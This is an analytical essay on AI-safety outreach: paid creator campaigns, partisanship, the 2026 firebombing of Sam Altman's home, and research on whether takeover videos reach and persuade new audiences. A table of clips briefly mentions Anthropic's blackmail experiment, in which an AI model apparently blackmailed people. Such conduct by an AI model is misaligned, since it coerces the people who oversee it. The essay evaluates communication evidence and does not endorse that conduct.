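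Disclosure rules deal with only part of the problem. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission expects creators to reveal any "material connection" to an advertiser, such as payment, clearly enough that viewers will notice. It tells them to put the disclosure in the video itself, not just in the description. The commission wrote this guidance with products and services in mind and has limited powers over nonprofits, so it is unclear how far the guidance covers a charity that pays for a warning about AI. YouTube also requires creators to declare paid placements, sponsorships and endorsements, and then shows viewers a short label.

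None of these rules requires a creator to disclose where the sponsor's money came from. A label can be legal and still give viewers no information about the donors, as happened with posts for Build American AI on the industry's side. AI safety groups could answer the "dark money" charge quite easily by publishing their large donors and every creator they pay, with the amounts. They would then be in a much better position to demand the same from the super PACs.

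### Whether the issue becomes partisan

Merve Hickok runs the Center for AI & Digital Policy, a nonprofit that works on fairness and accountability in AI. She thinks the money going to both camps has already split policymakers into those who "lean into" AI safety and those who push back against it, as the Trump administration does. Meanwhile, she says, AI's effects on civil rights need more attention. Her organisation competes for that attention, but it has no obvious stake in which camp wins.

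Mass campaigns could make the split worse. A technical proposal such as testing AI systems before release can pass quietly if few voters have heard of it. Once it is associated with a famous movement, politicians may support or oppose it to show whose side they are on. According to Field, the online debate has already turned tribal, with "doomer" and "accelerationist" used as insults. Some of the movement's new recruits also find it embarrassing. An opera singer at the Berkeley camp told Transformer that she felt "the ick so much" at a protest against the AI race, and that the protest made the group easy to mock.

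The Future of Life Institute's Ben Cumming answers that no other issue has Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders, or Glenn Beck and Ralph Nader, "fighting for the same thing." All four, along with labour unions and a conservative think tank, endorsed a declaration that calls for keeping humans in charge and holding AI companies accountable. This is good evidence that the issue doesn't yet belong to one party, but weaker evidence that the endorsers would agree on a law, because nearly anyone can support keeping humans in charge, and many of them don't share the fear of extinction.

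Hickok's complaint is mostly about rival money, though, and the industry's super PACs would keep spending even if AI safety groups stayed off TikTok. The industry would then get to decide what the public hears. It might be better for safety groups to avoid tying their message to a party, and to use creators with conservative audiences as well as liberal ones.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

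At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and started a small fire on a metal gate. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. Prosecutors say he then went to OpenAI's headquarters, hit its glass doors with a chair and told guards he wanted to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. No one was hurt.

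Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was among the industry figures who blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers." A company spokesperson was more even-handed, rejecting violence against anyone on any side of the debate (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Altman wrote that anxiety about AI is justified but that people should "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics."

Evidence links the attack to fears of extinction. Police found a document on Moreno-Gama that discussed "our impending extinction" and threatened Altman, according to Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Prosecutors say it also listed names and addresses of AI executives. A Substack account in his name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He had joined the Discord server of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems.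 In early December he wrote there that "it's time to actually act," and a moderator warned him that calls for violence would lead to a ban, according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026).

His motive is less clear than those writings suggest. His lawyer told reporters that he had publicly supported peaceful measures against the danger of AI and was having a mental health crisis, according to Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that by July she was describing acute psychosis. The court also heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution, although the defence wasn't seeking that. He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder, and the July hearing didn't settle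 any of the facts. A defence lawyer has an incentive to emphasise illness, and OpenAI has one to emphasise its critics' language. Illness and ideas can also act together, since someone in a crisis may seize on whatever frightening belief they come across.

AI safety groups immediately condemned the attack. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute said that violence and intimidation "have no place in the conversation about the future of AI." Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reports that PauseAI and Stop AI, a separate group, each said Moreno-Gama had never been a member. PauseAI added that he had posted about 34 messages on its server in roughly two years and that none explicitly called for violence.

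Moreno-Gama's case is weak evidence about the effects of short videos. He had spent about two years around the subject and had written about it, so he was not a casual viewer. Violence has also been linked to AI issues other than extinction. Days earlier, someone fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre, and the councillor found a note under his doormat that read "No data centers."

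The worry about a mass audience holds despite these doubts, because it rests mainly on the audience's size. If ten million people hear that a few named executives are about to kill their families, almost none of them will do anything violent, but a single person could carry out an attack. The same is true of any serious warning about powerful people, and few people think journalists should stop exposing dangerous factories because of it. But communicators should be careful how they describe the people involved. One poster from the Berkeley camp, at a protest in San Francisco in July, read "EVEN THE CEOs WILL DIE." This was a terrible slogan to use three months after a firebomb attack on a chief executive's house, even though it presumably meant that a takeover would spare nobody.

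The takeover argument gives a good reason against violence. If the danger comes from a technology that nobody can control and many companies are racing to build, attacking one executive wouldn't stop it, and would make the governments that could stop it less willing to listen. One sentence in a short video is enough to explain this, but videos that name a villain are probably the least likely to include it, even though they need it most.

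## Whether posts and videos reach new people

Both the hopes and the fears about a mass audience depend on takeover videos reaching people outside the AI safety movement. View counts can't show whether they do, because they don't separate the number of plays from the number of viewers, or from the number of viewers who were new to the idea. For example, a hypothetical clip with a million views might have had 600,000 viewers, of whom 50,000 had never heard the argument that AI could take control.

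Creators' private statistics could separate some of these numbers, but creators have published very few of them.

| Figure | What it would tell an outsider | Who has published it for takeover videos |
|---|---|---|
| Unique viewers | Roughly how many people are behind the views | Apparently nobody |
| New and returning viewers | How many people had watched the channel before | Apparently nobody |
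| Traffic source | Whether viewers came from recommendations, search or links elsewhere | AI in Context, in part |
| Subscribers or followers gained | How many people wanted more | AI in Context and Michaël Trazzi, who makes short clips |

Even with a full set of these figures, the only way to find out whether the idea was new to viewers is to ask them.

One enthusiast can also appear in several channels' totals. In *Rethinking the Impact of AI Safety Videos*, Trazzi says he listened to a podcast interview about *AI 2027* and read the full text before he watched Drew Spartz's video and then the AI in Context film, so he already knew the material when he saw either video. His impression from talking to people who watch AI safety videos on YouTube is that they tend to subscribe to all the channels. If he is right, adding up the channels' views counts the same people repeatedly.

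Campaigners may overestimate how many people are completely new to the idea of AI takeover, since most Americans already worry at least somewhat about AI dominating humans and many people have seen *Terminator*. But most of them have probably never heard the argument explained step by step, so a video could still be their first serious account of it.

### How much sharing adds

A post can travel beyond its starting audience if viewers pass it on. Suppose S people see it directly and each viewer brings in r new viewers on average. The starting audience brings in rS people, who bring in r²S more, and so on. If r is below 1, each round is smaller than the last, and the total is:

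S + rS + r²S + … = S/(1 − r)

Harvard Business Review's *Viral Marketing for the Real World* (2007) gives this formula for advertisements. A starting audience of 10,000 grows to a total of 12,500 with an r of 0.2, or 50,000 with an r of 0.8. In MediaPost's *Pure Viral Marketing a Pipe Dream*, an r of 0.5 turns 10,000 people into 20,000.

A small increase in r adds the most people when r is already high. Raising r from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the total to 100,000, while raising it from 0.2 to 0.3 adds fewer than 1,800 people. Doubling the starting audience doubles the total whatever r is. In a longer version of the article, Watts, Peretti and Frumin (2016) therefore tell big companies not to rely on viral marketing. They recommend "Big Seed Marketing", which means paying for a large starting audience and treating any sharing as a bonus.

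The formula holds only if r stays the same in every round. In practice r probably falls, because a person's friends tend to know each other. For example, the third person to post a clip in the same group chat reaches nobody new.

Measured values of r are low. In *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks*, Goel, Watts and Goldstein traced how people adopted seven things online, including a charity campaign, a paid phone service and YouTube videos posted on Twitter (now X). Each person who adopted independently led to an average of 1.1 to 1.4 adopters, including themselves. That corresponds to an r of about 0.09 to 0.29, which would turn 10,000 people into 11,000 to 14,000. In 96% of the YouTube cases, nobody followed the first person in posting the video.

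These figures count people who did something, such as posting a link or buying phone credit, and leave out anyone who watches a video and tells nobody. A single repost from a popular account can also bring in thousands of viewers, so the r for views could be higher. An r of 0.8 would still be far above any value in the study, so a campaign shouldn't plan on it.

### Long chains or one big broadcast

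Low averages could hide a few posts that spread through long chains of people. In *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016) looked for such posts among about a billion cases in which someone introduced a video, picture, news story or petition to Twitter between July 2011 and June 2012. Only about one case in 4,000 led to at least 100 people posting the item.

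For those rare successes, the researchers averaged the number of reposts separating each pair of people who had posted the item. If 99 people repost something directly from one celebrity, nearly every pair is two reposts apart, so the average is about 2. If 100 people pass it along in a chain, each reposting from the person before, the average is about 34. A high average means the item spread from person to person.

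For videos and pictures, the typical figure was below 3, even when 10,000 or more people had posted the item. Some did spread through long chains. Posts of the same size showed almost every mixture of chain and broadcast, and most of the successful ones involved some of both. A video's popularity was almost unrelated to whether it had spread through a chain. The size of the largest single broadcast was a much better explanation for why some posts got big.

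The typical figure for petitions, by contrast, was 7 or 8, which is what you would get from three or four rounds of sharing. The Team Human campaign asks viewers to sign a statement, so it might spread from person to person more than an ordinary takeover video would. However, Goel and colleagues suspect that petitions depended on person-to-person sharing because few large accounts promoted them, and some very large channels support Team Human.

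Twitter users in 2011 and 2012 mostly saw posts from accounts they followed. In a recommendation feed, the platform itself often shows a post to many people. So the Twitter research is a better guide to what people deliberately share than to what TikTok or YouTube Shorts shows them.

Asking supporters to repost a post again is unlikely to reach many new people. *Attentional DoS* (2026) compared posts on X that the same accounts had reposted more than once with similar posts that had no repeats. The results fit the explanation that a repeat shows the post again to the reposter's own audience, and the size of that audience limits the gain. An AI safety group would probably reach more new people through one repost by an account with a different audience than through a second round of reposts by its own supporters.

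### AI in Context's first two films

*Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context’s First Two Videos* (ChanaMessinger, 2025) is probably the fullest public account of a takeover video's audience. The team had expected its film about *AI 2027* to get 15,000 to 50,000 views.

| | *AI 2027* film | MechaHitler film |
|---|---|---|
| Views by late December 2025 | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| New subscribers | About 197,000 | About 50,000 |
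| New subscribers per 100 views | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Share of traffic from outside YouTube | 4% | 1.1% |

The *AI 2027* film had been out three months longer, but the team says views of both had slowed by then, so the extra time probably doesn't explain the gap.

The *AI 2027* film clearly reached far beyond 80,000 Hours' existing readers. The organisation promoted it in a newsletter to 500,000 people, but all identified links from outside YouTube accounted for only 4% of the film's views, or about 356,000. YouTube may have counted some newsletter clicks under "direct or unknown sources" instead. Even if every newsletter reader had watched the film once, they would account for less than 6% of its views.

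The traffic figures also give a rough idea of how much sharing helped. In the formula above, r equals the share of the final audience that arrived because someone passed the video on. If all the outside traffic came from viewers sharing a link, r would be 0.04 for the *AI 2027* film and 0.011 for the MechaHitler film. Sharing would then have made their audiences about 4% and 1% larger than they would have been without it. The true figures could be higher, since links in private messages are hard to trace, and the team says people passed the *AI 2027* film around in group chats. But YouTube's recommendations almost certainly brought in most of the viewers.

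The team could see no increase in views of the MechaHitler film after a famous creator, Hank Green, recommended it. He did so in a community post, a short message on his YouTube channel, and told people to watch the film twice so that YouTube would show it to everyone. The team thinks he did help it gain subscribers, because so many commenters said they had subscribed because of him. The lack of a visible increase in views is a little surprising given the research on large broadcasts, but many of his followers may never have seen the post, and a few tens of thousands of extra views would be hard to spot in the graph of a film that got 2.7 million.

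The MechaHitler film's views came mainly from people who hadn't subscribed to the channel, though many of them could have seen the earlier film, *AI 2027*. If all 197,000 people who subscribed after *AI 2027* had watched the MechaHitler film once, they would account for about 7% of its views.

It is harder to tell whether these strangers were new to the subject. The share of people who clicked on the *AI 2027* film when YouTube offered it to them rose over time. The team takes this as a sign that YouTube found people who liked the film even more than the early viewers, many of whom came from the newsletter. That may have increased views without reaching many newcomers, because people who already follow AI are the most likely to click. The share could also have risen because the team kept improving the title and thumbnail.

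Some commenters objected that language models are only "prediction tools" and can't become superintelligent, so at least some viewers came from outside the movement. But 97.3% of the people who rated the film liked it, as you would expect if YouTube had shown it mostly to people inclined to agree, although viewers who dislike a video often leave without rating it.

The team admits it doesn't have good data on who is watching. It thinks its viewers would have been less likely than readers of the 80,000 Hours website to find the organisation some other way. That is plausible, but those viewers could still have heard about AI takeover risk elsewhere.

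### Trazzi's clips

Trazzi wanted to reach younger people who get their information from TikTok. He is a former machine learning engineer who had directed a documentary about SB 1047, a California AI bill. In the summer of 2025 he began posting clips, mostly cut from other people's interviews, every day on TikTok and YouTube. He told his donors that the clips got 2.6 million views between 10 and 23 August, and another 2.4 million in the following two weeks, split evenly between the two platforms.

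| Clip | Views reported by Trazzi |
|---|---|
| Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, on AI in the next year or two | 1.2 million |
| Sam Altman on why ChatGPT logs may not stay private in a lawsuit | 600,000 |
| Altman on chatbots that flatter their users | 400,000 |
| Why nobody can retrain once AI takes every job | 300,000 |
| Tristan Harris, a critic of technology companies, on Anthropic's blackmail experiment | 176,000 |
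| Eliezer Yudkowsky on "If anyone builds it everyone dies" | 68,000 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo on very rapid AI progress | 55,000 |

Although Trazzi chose these clips as highlights and counted their views on different dates, the clips closest to takeover got far fewer views than the ones about Schmidt's predictions or privacy. Schmidt's clip alone accounted for nearly half of the views in the first two weeks. Trazzi partly intended this. He posts general clips about the importance of AI to attract people, and hopes they will then watch the ones about safety. His total therefore counts every time someone started a clip about AI, and far fewer people heard anything about losing control of it.

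He has good evidence of reaching strangers. His TikTok following grew from 2,000 to 14,400 in the first two weeks. Even if all 14,400 had followed him from the start and watched three clips every day, they would have accounted for about 600,000 of the 2.6 million views. A few more views may have come from his YouTube subscribers, but most viewers can't have been following him already.

It is less clear whether viewers came back. Trazzi thinks people usually need to meet the argument several times before they act on it. He expected TikTok to keep showing his videos to the 3% to 4% of viewers who liked, shared, commented or followed. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025), an analysis of TikTok users' viewing data, found that a user's recommendations changed little after they liked or shared a video, which gives some reason to doubt this. Following an account may work better, but only a small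 fraction of his viewers did that.

About 0.5% of viewers clicked through to Trazzi's profile. Those roughly 5,000 visits led to about 4,000 views of the three videos pinned there, so people who looked at the profile often wanted to see more. They may have been new to AI safety or already interested in it. Trazzi's updates up to early September 2025 don't include viewers' ages or how many were new to the topic, and no later audience data seem to be public. His idea that TikTok reaches younger people who don't watch AI safety videos on YouTube is sensible, but he hasn't published anything that tests it.

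### Text posts about takeover

Documented view counts for text posts are scarce. Journalists report the posts that take off, and very few people publish a list of their posts that didn't. Jacob Coxon's resignation post got more than 100 million views. A member of the AI in Context team posted on X about the *AI 2027* film and got a much more ordinary 34,000. The gap is so wide that communicators can't use either figure to predict how many views their own posts will get.

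X counts a view whenever a post appears on someone's screen, so the number of readers is probably much smaller than the number of views. Still, Coxon's post must have reached far beyond the AI safety movement. Species, one of the larger YouTube channels on the subject, had about 300,000 subscribers in the spring of 2026, and each would have had to see the post more than 300 times to account for all its views.

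Outsiders can't easily find out how Coxon's post spread. *Prestige bias drives the viral spread of content reposted by influencers* (2024) explains that X's data don't directly show who reposted from whom, so its researchers had to assume that each person got a post from the most recent account that could have shown it to them. The same data couldn't establish for certain whether Coxon's warning spread mainly through chains of worried friends or through a few very large accounts. If large accounts were the main route, another group could perhaps repeat part of his success by winning over their owners. Chains of friends would be much harder to arrange. In either case, an unknown researcher with a similar message shouldn't expect similar numbers.

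### How much AI content is about existential risk

These posts compete with a huge amount of other material about AI. *Memes > Doom*, a 2026 study on the Substack publication Free Systems, looked at about 25,000 TikTok and YouTube videos from that year, which had more than two billion views in total. The researchers found the videos by searching for keywords linked to positive or negative feelings about AI, and transcribed them with software. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 then filtered the videos for relevance and attitude, checked the results more strictly, and gave each video a topic. The researchers set the confidence required for a classification by comparing samples with their own judgements, and weighted the topics by views.

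They found about three times as much content that adopts AI as content that resists it. Content that adopts AI doesn't necessarily praise it. The largest group is memes and visual effects, such as dancing pandas, followed by tips on using AI to find a job or get work done.

| Resisting content | Share |
|---|---|
| Theft of creative work | 22% |
| Deepfakes and misinformation | 19% |
| Job losses | 13% |
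| General hatred of AI | 13% |
| Existential risk | 8% |
| Energy and data centres | 6% |

If the three-to-one ratio also holds for views, existential risk accounts for only about 2% of total views. Many of the most popular videos on the subject show a well-known figure such as Geoffrey Hinton giving a warning, or summarise what such people think. Trazzi makes this kind of clip. The study also found stranger material, including a TikTok warning that AI "can be very demonic".

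Even the 8% probably overstates how much of this content is about takeover. One of the study's examples is about the danger if Anthropic's new model "gets into the wrong hands", which is a worry about people misusing AI rather than AI taking over.

Two readers questioned how the researchers had counted adoption. One pointed out that they had classified the creator's attitude and ignored the audience's, so a video with two million views and a comment section full of complaints about "AI slop" would count the same as one that viewers loved. That reader thought the ratio might only show that AI makes videos cheap to produce. The other doubted that AI-generated memes belong on the positive side, since someone can use AI to make a silly video without having any opinion about AI.

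Memes and effects make up 43% of the adopting content, so excluding them lowers the ratio from 3 to 1 to about 1.7 to 1. The choice of keywords also weakens the ratio, because a search with more negative terms would presumably have found more negative videos. The ratio is therefore a poor measure of what the public thinks of AI. The finding that existential risk is a small subject on these platforms seems more reliable, since only a very odd choice of keywords would have missed a large one.

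If only about 2% of this content concerns existential risk, many people who see AI videos every week may never have seen a serious one about takeover, so communicators may have a new audience to reach. But recommendation feeds will probably show a new takeover video mainly to people who already watch videos of Geoffrey Hinton.

### Which approaches find newcomers

There is no direct evidence that any approach reaches people who hadn't heard of the idea. The best indirect evidence is for creators whose audiences follow them for other subjects. Avalon Warren's account is about hair and fashion, and SciShow, whose viewers ControlAI paid to reach, covers science in general. A takeover video made for either audience should reach many people who have never heard the argument, even if it gets fewer views than a hit on a channel about AI. Much of this advantage disappears if the platform recommends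 the video mainly to people who like AI videos rather than to the creator's usual viewers.

AI in Context and Trazzi have reached many people who weren't already following them. Most groups can't show that much, but it doesn't establish that the subject was new to those people, and many of the people Trazzi reached watched clips about something else. Coxon's post almost certainly reached newcomers because so many people saw it, but he had just left a famous company, which he can't do again. The case is weakest for long-established AI safety channels, because their regular viewers have heard the argument many times. To reach new people, a video on one of these channels would need to spread well beyond its subscribers.

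There are also a few personal stories. The founder of the Frame Fellowship writes in *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* that AI in Context, Robert Miles and Yudkowsky and Soares's book are many people's first contact with AI safety. The founder came across the *AI 2027* report a few months after university, turned down a well-paid consulting job and moved to the San Francisco Bay Area to work on the problem. This is an example of reaching a newcomer, but such stories come from people who stayed, because someone who watched a takeover film and lost interest is unlikely to write about it.

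Better evidence wouldn't be hard to collect. Before a sponsored video comes out, the sponsor could pay a survey company to ask some of the creator's regular viewers whether they have heard the argument that AI could take control from humans, and what they remember of it. A poll on the creator's own channel would be cheaper, but it would mostly reach loyal fans. If nine in ten viewers already know the argument, a million views will introduce it to fairly few people, and the sponsor might reach more new people through a smaller channel on an unrelated subject, such as gardening.

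## Whether a short exposure changes beliefs

A viewer can watch a video about AI takeover to the end without changing their beliefs. YouTube's statistics don't show whether viewers understood the argument or changed their minds, so researchers have to ask them.

Surveying people before and after they see a message is cheap, but the results can mislead. Someone who has just read an alarming article can guess which answer the researcher hopes for. Many people also won't remember the number they gave ten minutes earlier, so their answer may change even if their belief hasn't. A randomly chosen comparison group deals with the forgetting but only partly with the guessing, and few studies of takeover messages have one.

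### Five headlines about catastrophe

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest test, three experiments with 10,800 people. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, registered their hypotheses in advance. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

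One group read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of The New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results.

Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely it was within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed these ratings. The last column shows whether each result stayed statistically significant after adjusting for the large number of hypotheses.

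| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in points | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
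| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of present harms | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Just misses |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

A rise of 0.28 on a five-point scale is equivalent to 28 people in every 100 moving up one step and the rest not changing their answer. The effect is real but small for five alarming headlines in a row. It is also unclear what the participants came to believe. For the capability question, they rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a harm, so someone could give a higher answer without expecting a catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this problem after the first experiment and added the separate questions about likelihood and impact.

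The headlines didn't change people's priorities either. Those who had just read about a catastrophe still thought AI was more likely to cause present harms, such as bias and job losses, than to cause one.

### The distraction objection

Hoes and Gilardi designed these experiments to test the common objection that takeover warnings draw attention away from the harm AI is already doing. A 2023 Nature editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, told people to stop talking about "tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

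The objection is that attention, money and lawmakers' time are limited, and warnings about a speculative takeover draw them away from biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography, which have victims now. Every other problem looks minor next to the end of humanity, so the public and politicians put off dealing with harms they could reduce today. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that the UK's House of Lords made a version of this point when it called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers. The article adds that when wealthy groups in rich countries talk about existential risk, they encourage investment in digital technology at the expense of the global South and overlook people who are already suffering.

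Some critics say the warnings benefit technology companies. In their view, claiming that AI could overpower humanity makes the technology seem impressive, which attracts investors. The warnings also give executives a prominent role in the debate, which they can use to argue for self-regulation.

The experiments are good evidence against the part of the objection about individuals. If worry about one harm used up the worry available for others, the catastrophe headlines should have lowered concern about present harms. In the first experiment they slightly raised it. Concern fell by 0.42 points in the second experiment, but the larger third experiment didn't repeat that fall. Calculated from the published figures, the plausible effect in the third experiment ranges from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A fall as large as the earlier one therefore looks unlikely, although the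 third experiment had people rate more statements and so wasn't an exact repeat.

But a person can give every harm a high rating, while newspapers have limited front-page space and parliaments can pass only so many laws in a year. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but says it leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes claims only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*.

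The claim that warnings about existential risk distract institutions from present harms also has weaknesses. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT set off the investment boom and the boom then made people worry about existential risk. Even if the warnings did bring in money, that wouldn't necessarily stop anyone from dealing with present harms. The paper accepts that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could be a real distraction.

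The objection that takeover risk distracts from present harms probably applies more to ministers than to TikTok viewers. Existential risk makes up such a small share of AI videos that a clip about takeover is more likely to displace entertainment than a report on biased hiring software.

### More worry, same policies

AI safety groups mostly want people to support particular policies, and worry doesn't always lead to that. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) describes an experiment in which Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave 2,440 American adults different forecasts of when very powerful AI would arrive, from 2026 to 2060. Earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the dates did not meaningfully change when people expected job losses or whether people supported measures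 such as retraining. The experiment was about jobs, but it suggests that an early date alone may not persuade people to support AI safety policies.

A threat may need to feel personal before a short exposure changes beliefs about it. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The As-If Machine*, using two risks unrelated to AI takeover. In the first experiment, some of the 1,007 participants spent about six minutes writing a story with an AI's help about their own life, in which funding cuts had left them waiting 14 months to see a specialist. Others read a professionally written story on the same broad subject, or used the same software to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The second experiment, with 894 participants, replaced funding cuts with a cyberattack on satellites.

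The researchers measured the effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers normally vary.

| Effect of the personal story | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt, compared with the professional story | +0.36 | +0.38 |
| How close the risk felt, compared with unrelated writing | +0.80 | +0.90 |
| Policy views, compared with the professional story | +0.16 | +0.54 |
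| Policy views, compared with unrelated writing | +0.10 (could be chance) | +0.67 |

The personal story made both risks feel closer by nearly the same amount, but it changed policy views much more for satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected this because satellite security is a less polarising subject. In the science funding experiment, the story changed the policy views of people who knew little about the subject and had almost no effect on other people's.

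This somewhat supports Trippenbach and colleagues' idea that people respond better to threats they can connect with their own lives. It also gives AI safety groups another reason to keep takeover out of party politics. But writing about yourself for six minutes takes far more effort than watching a clip, so a video that merely includes a line like "imagine this happened to you" probably won't do as much.

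### Longer reading about catastrophe

Hou and colleagues gave 97 people a much longer exposure than five headlines. Between January and May 2026, these people read extracts from three alarming published articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms. One article compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Participants' answers counted only if they passed a reading test.

Hou and colleagues report the results as Bayes factors, which compare how well two explanations fit the same data. A factor of 37 in favour of a change means that the answers were 37 times more probable if views had changed than if they hadn't. The factor measures how strong the evidence for a change is, but it doesn't measure how big the change was.

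The factor was about 147,000 for the view that AI has a negative effect on society and about 37 for lower confidence in safety testing. The evidence favoured little or no change, by a factor of seven, in views on whether AI will replace people at work. The result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, the question closest to takeover, because 97 people were too few to tell whether the articles had changed those views.

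The questions on losing control and on safety testing also differed before and after the reading, and everyone got the two sets in the same order, so some of the fall in confidence could have come from the change in questions. The question about society was the same both times, which makes that result more reliable, but Hou and colleagues still compared these readers only with their own earlier answers.

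The readers also described a chatbot in more human terms after reading the articles. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but the factor was only 2.7, and they call a factor of 2.9 weak in the next paragraph of their paper.

### When the message includes the other side

The arguments in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* are closer in length to a short script. Katja Grace and Nathan Young asked about 570 Americans how likely advanced AI was to wipe out humanity or leave it largely powerless, showed each person one of eleven arguments, and then asked again. Most of the arguments came from AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, which gives each argument in a few steps, followed by objections.

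In the main round of 500 people, which left out the objections, 65% gave the same answer both times, 20% gave a higher one and 15% a lower one. The average estimate started at 24%, though half of the participants gave 11% or less, and it rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

In the first round, which included the objections, 21 people lowered their estimate, seven raised it, and 12 didn't change it. This baffled Grace and Young at first, because many of those who became less worried also said the argument was fairly compelling. They now think the objections were responsible. The sample of 40 people was small, and Grace and Young compared separate rounds instead of randomly assigning people to see the objections or not. Still, three times as many people lowered their estimate as raised it, a difference large enough to take seriously.

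A creator who adds "plenty of experts think I'm wrong" makes a clip more accurate but perhaps less persuasive. One reader of the survey suggested following each objection with a reply, which might at least cancel out the effect of mentioning it. A long video has room for replies, but a one-minute clip hardly does.

The argument from expert opinion did worst, even though campaigners use it constantly. Another reader noticed that its example of an expert estimate was 5%, lower than many participants had already given. If that explains the result, telling viewers that a typical AI researcher puts the risk at 5% may reassure some of them.

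Grace and Young call their survey "small and scrappy", and with roughly 45 people per argument, much of the ranking could be luck. The result for an argument they included as a check, whose only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music, also suggests taking the rankings lightly. It came third from the bottom at raising people's estimates but third from the top for how compelling people found it. People who used a slider also changed their answers more often than those who typed a number or pressed a button.

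### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what 89 people thought before and after a roughly hour-long event for a Harvard audience on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares first made his case in a 13-minute talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections, and the audience asked questions at the end.

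Survey respondents chose one of seven ranges for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent, severe loss of power if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Kestin and Soares averaged the midpoints of the chosen ranges. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, with 29 people choosing a higher range and six choosing a lower one.

| Earlier familiarity with the argument | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in percentage points |
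|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One more person had heard nothing at all. The fall among self-described experts comes from only two people, so it means very little.

These figures probably overstate the talk's effect. There was no comparison group, and one of the two researchers was the speaker, who was trying to persuade the audience. People who attend a weekday evening talk arguing that AI will kill everyone are unlikely to be typical, and before the talk they already put the risk at around ten times the usual answer from AI researchers. About 180 people attended and 40 filled in only the first survey, so the second may have missed some who left unimpressed. Those who stayed may have felt some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll.

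The larger change among newcomers is still worth taking seriously, because Ashkinaze and colleagues found a similar pattern in their randomised experiments. But newcomers may have changed their answers more easily because they had barely thought about the question, and the next speaker could change them back. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the event, when an hour of new arguments might have made some people realise how little they had known.

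Soares replied immediately to Kestin's objections, whereas the objections in the first AI Impacts round got no immediate reply. The audience still became more worried overall, which fits the suggestion that an objection weakens the case less when someone answers it. This is only weak evidence, because the two audiences differed in most other ways.

### Three minutes of reading, and older tests

Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* reports the most striking percentage, but its design is one of the weakest. Wilson gave 100 Americans one of four short texts, and 79% said it had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks. Participants spent about three minutes on the whole survey. Wilson concludes that brief explanations can definitely change people's concern.

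His figures don't justify that confidence. He never asked people how worried they were before reading, only whether the text had changed their concern. They could choose among three degrees of "more concerned" but only one "less concerned", which hints to respondents which answer is expected. Twenty of the respondents were his friends and family, who may have wanted to help him. A story about gradually losing control to AI got the highest average and a text about AI taking its goals literally got the lowest, but the differences among the four texts could easily be due to chance.

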